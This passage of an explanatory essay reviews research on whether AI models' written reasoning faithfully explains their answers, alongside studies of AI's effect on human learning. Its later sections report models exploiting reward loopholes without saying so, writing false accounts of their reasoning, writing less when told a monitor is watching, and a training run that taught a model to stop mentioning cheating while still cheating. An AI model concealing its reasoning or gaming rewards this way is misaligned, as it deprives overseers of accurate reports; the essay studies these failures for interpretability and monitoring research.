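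This is one person's memory from half a century ago, and Gowers calls it partly a reconstruction. It supports the claim that people learn by working on a problem, but it doesn't show that they can't learn by reading a solution. Researchers could find out whether an AI proof has improved people's understanding by adapting the test that Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters. They could ask mathematicians who had studied the proof to solve related problems that it doesn't settle, and compare their results with those of equally able mathematicians who knew only that the theorem was true.

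### Explanations compared with answers

Experiments with students allow a more direct comparison, although the students were learning material that people already understood. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into three groups to practice mathematics. One group used books and notes, another used a chatbot that readily gave answers, and the third used a version that gave hints written with the help of teachers.

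During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, and the students with hints scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without help. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the hint group did about as well as the book group. So getting answers reduced what students learned, and getting hints didn't measurably change it. The hints may not explain all of the difference between the two chatbot groups, because the teachers had also given the hint version correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes.

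In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain ideas tended to do better than people who had it write the code. However, the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have already been more curious or capable.

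Experienced professionals may lose skills after they start working with a model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using a program that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the program, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

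The doctors' program marked a spot on the screen and left them nothing to work out. But the Go professionals had to beat human opponents without help, so they had a strong reason to study why a move was good. Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student whom 정 also interviewed, worries that mathematics students will end up like the doctors. He points out that a problem may have several solutions, but a student who asks a language model easily gets one and loses the chance to look for the others.

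## Can a language model explain its own answers?

A language model can state reasons for its answers in plain sentences, so most people can follow its explanations without learning to read a decision tree or a formula. Nearly all the difficulty lies in making these explanations faithful, because nothing in the way a model produces text guarantees that the reasons it states are the ones that led to its answer.

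Tests show that models' written reasoning often reveals a good deal about how they reached an answer, especially on hard problems. But it can omit whatever decided the answer. Without writing any reasoning, the newest models can also solve harder problems than earlier models could.

### Reasoning, explanation and dialogue

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text so far. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning can influence the answer, much as notes on paper help a person through a long calculation. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it.

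An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. It may be accurate, or it may be a plausible justification the model made up. In a dialogue, the user asks further questions and the model adapts its explanations to what the user seems to understand, so the explanations are meant to teach as well as to report.

Users often can't read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI companies let outsiders monitor, OpenAI gave users only summaries of its models' reasoning in May 2026. Anthropic offered the full text or a model-written summary, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can misrepresent the reasoning, which can itself differ from the process that produced the answer.

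Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 regarded them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 (38%) did.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by giving the model a known reason to change its answer. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Researchers ask the question again, adding a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and the model now answers B. The note is the only change, so it probably caused the switch. If the model justifies B with a chemical argument and never mentions the note, its explanation omits the likely cause.

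A single switch could also happen by chance, because a model's output is usually partly random. If a model answers B in 10 of 100 runs without the note and in 60 of 100 with it, about 10 of those 60 answers would probably have been B anyway. A fair test shouldn't mark the model down for not mentioning the note in those 10 runs.

Turpin and colleagues used a design like this in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the models' final answers, but their reasoning included no mention of it.

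In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic trained reasoning models to use their written reasoning more effectively. This made the reasoning more faithful, but only a little, and the gains soon levelled off. Anthropic also trained models on tasks with a loophole, an illegitimate way to get a high score. The models learned to use the loopholes, but in most cases they almost never said so in their reasoning. The commentary *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* adds that a model trained this way can learn to write a false account of how it reached its answer, which is worse than leaving something out.

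A larger study from March 2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared models' reasoning with the final answers users see. It covered 12 reasoning models with public weights and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
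| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader would have found the hint acknowledged in 87.7% of cases by reading the reasoning, but in only 32.8% by reading the answer alone. So for these models, most of the unfaithfulness a user would encounter came from not seeing the reasoning. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint, and acknowledging a hint isn't quite the same as saying that it decided the answer.

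*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness in such tests is only incompleteness. For example, if a bank refuses an applicant because of her low income and missed payments, an explanation that mentions only her income is true but incomplete. It would not help her much if her income is fixed and she could have caught up on the payments. How serious an omission is therefore depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

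Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. It asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. If it gives a coherent argument for each answer, something other than the arguments, such as a tendency to say yes to questions worded a certain way, probably decided at least one of the answers. The study concluded that models' reasoning is sometimes unfaithful even without planted hints.

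The same study examined blatantly illogical steps that models had written without acknowledging them. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning turned off, flagged an illogical step in all 13 of the questions where people had confirmed one. The study takes results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions. Flagging questions at random at that rate would catch all 13 only about 1% of the time, so Claude's flags probably weren't purely random. Still, finding an error in a finished text doesn't show that the model noticed it while writing.

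### Altering the written reasoning

Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Suppose a shop has 14 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 20. A model writes "14 × 12 = 168" and then "168 − 20 = 148". The researchers change 168 to 178 in the first step and let the model continue. If it answers 158, its answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 148, it has either corrected the mistake or worked out the total without relying on the text.

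In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning. As *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts, they compared models within one family, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended on it most. A plausible reason is that the smallest models gain little from writing out steps, while the largest can answer many of the questions without them.

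The title of that later paper points to a weakness of the measure, which partly reflects how easy the question is for the model. A model that can do 14 × 12 − 20 without writing anything will give the right answer whatever the researchers do to its notes. It will then get a low score for faithfulness, even if its original notes described the calculation correctly.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful even when the answer depends entirely on it. In the chemistry example, the professor's note might lead the model to write a biased argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, so the model would do well on this test. But it would fail the hint test, because the argument never mentions the note. We have little reason to accept a model's reasoning as a full account unless the model passes both tests.

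### Predicting answers to changed questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's explanation of one answer lets people predict its answers to related questions. They call this property counterfactual simulatability. The main differences from the earlier simulatability tests are that the model writes the explanations itself and people apply them to new questions.

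In one example, GPT-4 answered yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that a BLT contains bacon, which is pork, and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but it answered no.

Here the explanation is accurate about Morocco but misleading about how GPT-4 answers. The opposite can also happen. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", it is wrong about birds, but if it then answers that penguins can fly, the explanation correctly describes how the model answers such questions. Fact-checking an explanation therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful to the model.

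To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. People then judged which answer to each question, if any, followed from the explanation. Precision is the share of these inferred answers that match the actual answers of the model that gave the explanation. If people can infer answers to six of ten questions and the model gives the same answer to five of those six, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The four questions without an inferred answer don't count. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions people could answer from the explanation, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions.

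Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on picking the better of two replies to a post. Each model explained its answers in two ways, by reasoning before answering and by giving reasons afterwards. The table shows precision.

| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, reasons afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, reasons afterwards |
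|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Both tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's. Giving the reasons before the answer rather than after it made no clear difference to precision, although Chen and colleagues had expected reasons given first to be more precise because the answer depends on them.

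On StrategyQA, people could infer an answer from the explanation for about 59% of the related questions, and about 80% of those inferences were right. The explanations therefore led people to a correct prediction for only about 47% of all the related questions. On the other task, GPT-4 replaced the human judges because its judgments matched people's about as well as people's judgments matched one another's.

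To check the method, Chen and colleagues took questions that the models normally answered correctly and made them justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. People could not do this by judging plausibility, since their ratings had a correlation of only 0.012 with precision, although the ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with one another. Developers commonly train models on human approval, and this result suggests that such training could make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

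The study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts might have done nearly as well by assuming the model would be right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a better design, in which people and language models predict the answers before and after they see the explanations. The 2023 findings about particular models are also out of date, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came before reasoning models.

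### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Some researchers think the hint tests make written reasoning look less useful than it is. Following a professor's note takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But a model that can't do a long calculation in one go has to store intermediate results somewhere, and its own text is the obvious place. A reader who made this argument in a comment on Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* expected written reasoning to be much more revealing when a problem takes many steps.

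*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad the model uses for its work, not as an account of that work. When METR changed Anthropic's tests so that the models needed complex reasoning to use a clue, the models almost always wrote down the steps. METR also built a detector that could usually tell from the written reasoning whether a model had used a clue, even when the reasoning didn't mention using it. METR reports that Google DeepMind likewise found written reasoning more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task.

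OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) argues that, for most practical purposes, a model's reasoning doesn't have to be shown to be faithful as long as readers can use it to identify what they care about, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. By this standard, longer reasoning was usually more informative, and reading the reasoning worked better than looking only at the model's actions. But OpenAI was mostly concerned with catching misbehaviour. The standard is too weak for an applicant who wants to know why a model turned her down, because she needs the actual reason.

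*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the argument on hard tasks too. It distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for giving an answer. Suppose a company asks a model to compare two suppliers over ten years, and the model is slightly biased towards one of them. It may need to write out the calculation, and every line may be correct. But if the bias leads it to assume an inflation rate that favours that supplier, a reader will see the rate and not the reason for it, because the model can choose a rate without writing out its reasoning.

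The argument also applies to fewer tasks as models improve, because a problem that once needed written working may no longer need it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on how much models can do without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and they cover only mathematics.

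Part of the cause is ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more reasoning without writing it down when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, predicts better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence that better prediction has this effect and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has.

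Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that they had little control over their reasoning. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out something they had been told not to mention, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, these results don't show how often models leave things out in normal use. OpenAI has seen its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, which suggests that reasoning can change depending on who is expected to read it.

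Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's announcement, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI measures how well models can reason without text and how well they can control the text they write. It calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become less revealing as models improve. METR's 2025 result may therefore still hold for tasks that need written reasoning, but become less informative each year about the tasks people actually give to models.

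### Training models to explain themselves better

Rewarding models for good reasoning can make the problem worse if the reward targets the wrong thing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not used for any product, in which the training put pressure on the written reasoning. The share of loopholes that the model used to get a high score but failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned its loopholes about as often throughout. The pressure most likely taught the model to stop writing about loopholes without teaching it to stop using them.

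Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its reasoning carries information about its output, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. They first tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. For models with undamaged reasoning, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning.

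A model's written reasoning can predict its output perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model refuses loans because of applicants' postcodes but writes "income too low" whenever it is about to refuse. Anyone who reads those words will know the decision in advance, and changing them might change the decision. The applicant would still be wrong to think that a higher income would help her. To detect this, researchers would have to vary her income and postcode separately, as they would with any other black box.

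### Explaining through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al., 2025) proposes a different use for a model's ability to talk. In agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a person understand it over several rounds of conversation. The model works out what the person knows, doesn't know and may have misunderstood, and chooses its explanations accordingly. The person, in turn, comes to understand the model better.

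The model's picture of the user can be implicit, where the model only takes account of earlier remarks (for instance, that the user hasn't come across gravitational waves before), or explicit, where it keeps an organized record of what the user has understood and what still confuses them.

The advantage for learning is that a language model can adjust its explanation as the reader asks questions, whereas a rule list has the same length and terms for everyone. The loan applicant whose "character" was too low could ask what that means, and then which part of it she can change. If the model detected a misunderstanding in her question, it could correct that first. Being able to ask questions would be particularly useful for unfamiliar ideas like those in AlphaZero's chess, which the grandmasters had to work out from examples alone.

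A conversation is less complete than a global proxy, which gives an output for every case and so lets a reader look up cases that nobody thought to discuss. A conversation covers only what the user or the model brings up, and a user who has never heard of a factor is unlikely to ask about it. If the model doesn't mention the factor either, the user may come away confident and wrong. A detailed picture of the user could add to this danger, since it would help the model find the explanation that this particular person will accept. Chen and colleagues' result on plausibility shows that such acceptance is weak evidence of faithfulness.

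Conversation alone also doesn't make the answers faithful. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that fluent reasons need not reflect the computation that produced an output, and that a model may introduce further errors when it describes its own limitations. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to learn about the world than as a way to audit a model. A student who learns about gravitational waves from a conversation can check the physics in a textbook, but a person who asks why the model refused a loan would have to test its account with queries. Another language model could run those queries, as one did with the stroke models.

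The idea is difficult to evaluate. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* notes that the explanation depends on the path each conversation takes, so researchers can't easily repeat a result, compare two methods under the same conditions or isolate what made the difference. Kim and colleagues argue for pursuing this research but don't report a trial. Chen and colleagues suggested that follow-up questions might help people understand a model, but left dialogue to future work. The Turkish experiment with mathematics students is only indirect evidence, because its chatbot taught mathematics rather than explaining itself.

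With small changes, Chen and colleagues' test would work for conversations. Researchers could ask people to predict a model's answers to new questions, let them talk to the model, and then have them predict its answers to another set. A second group could read transcripts of those conversations instead of talking to the model. If both groups improved equally, the content of the explanations would account for the improvement. If the people who talked to the model improved more, that would be evidence that people understand a model better when it adapts to them, or at least when they can choose the questions.
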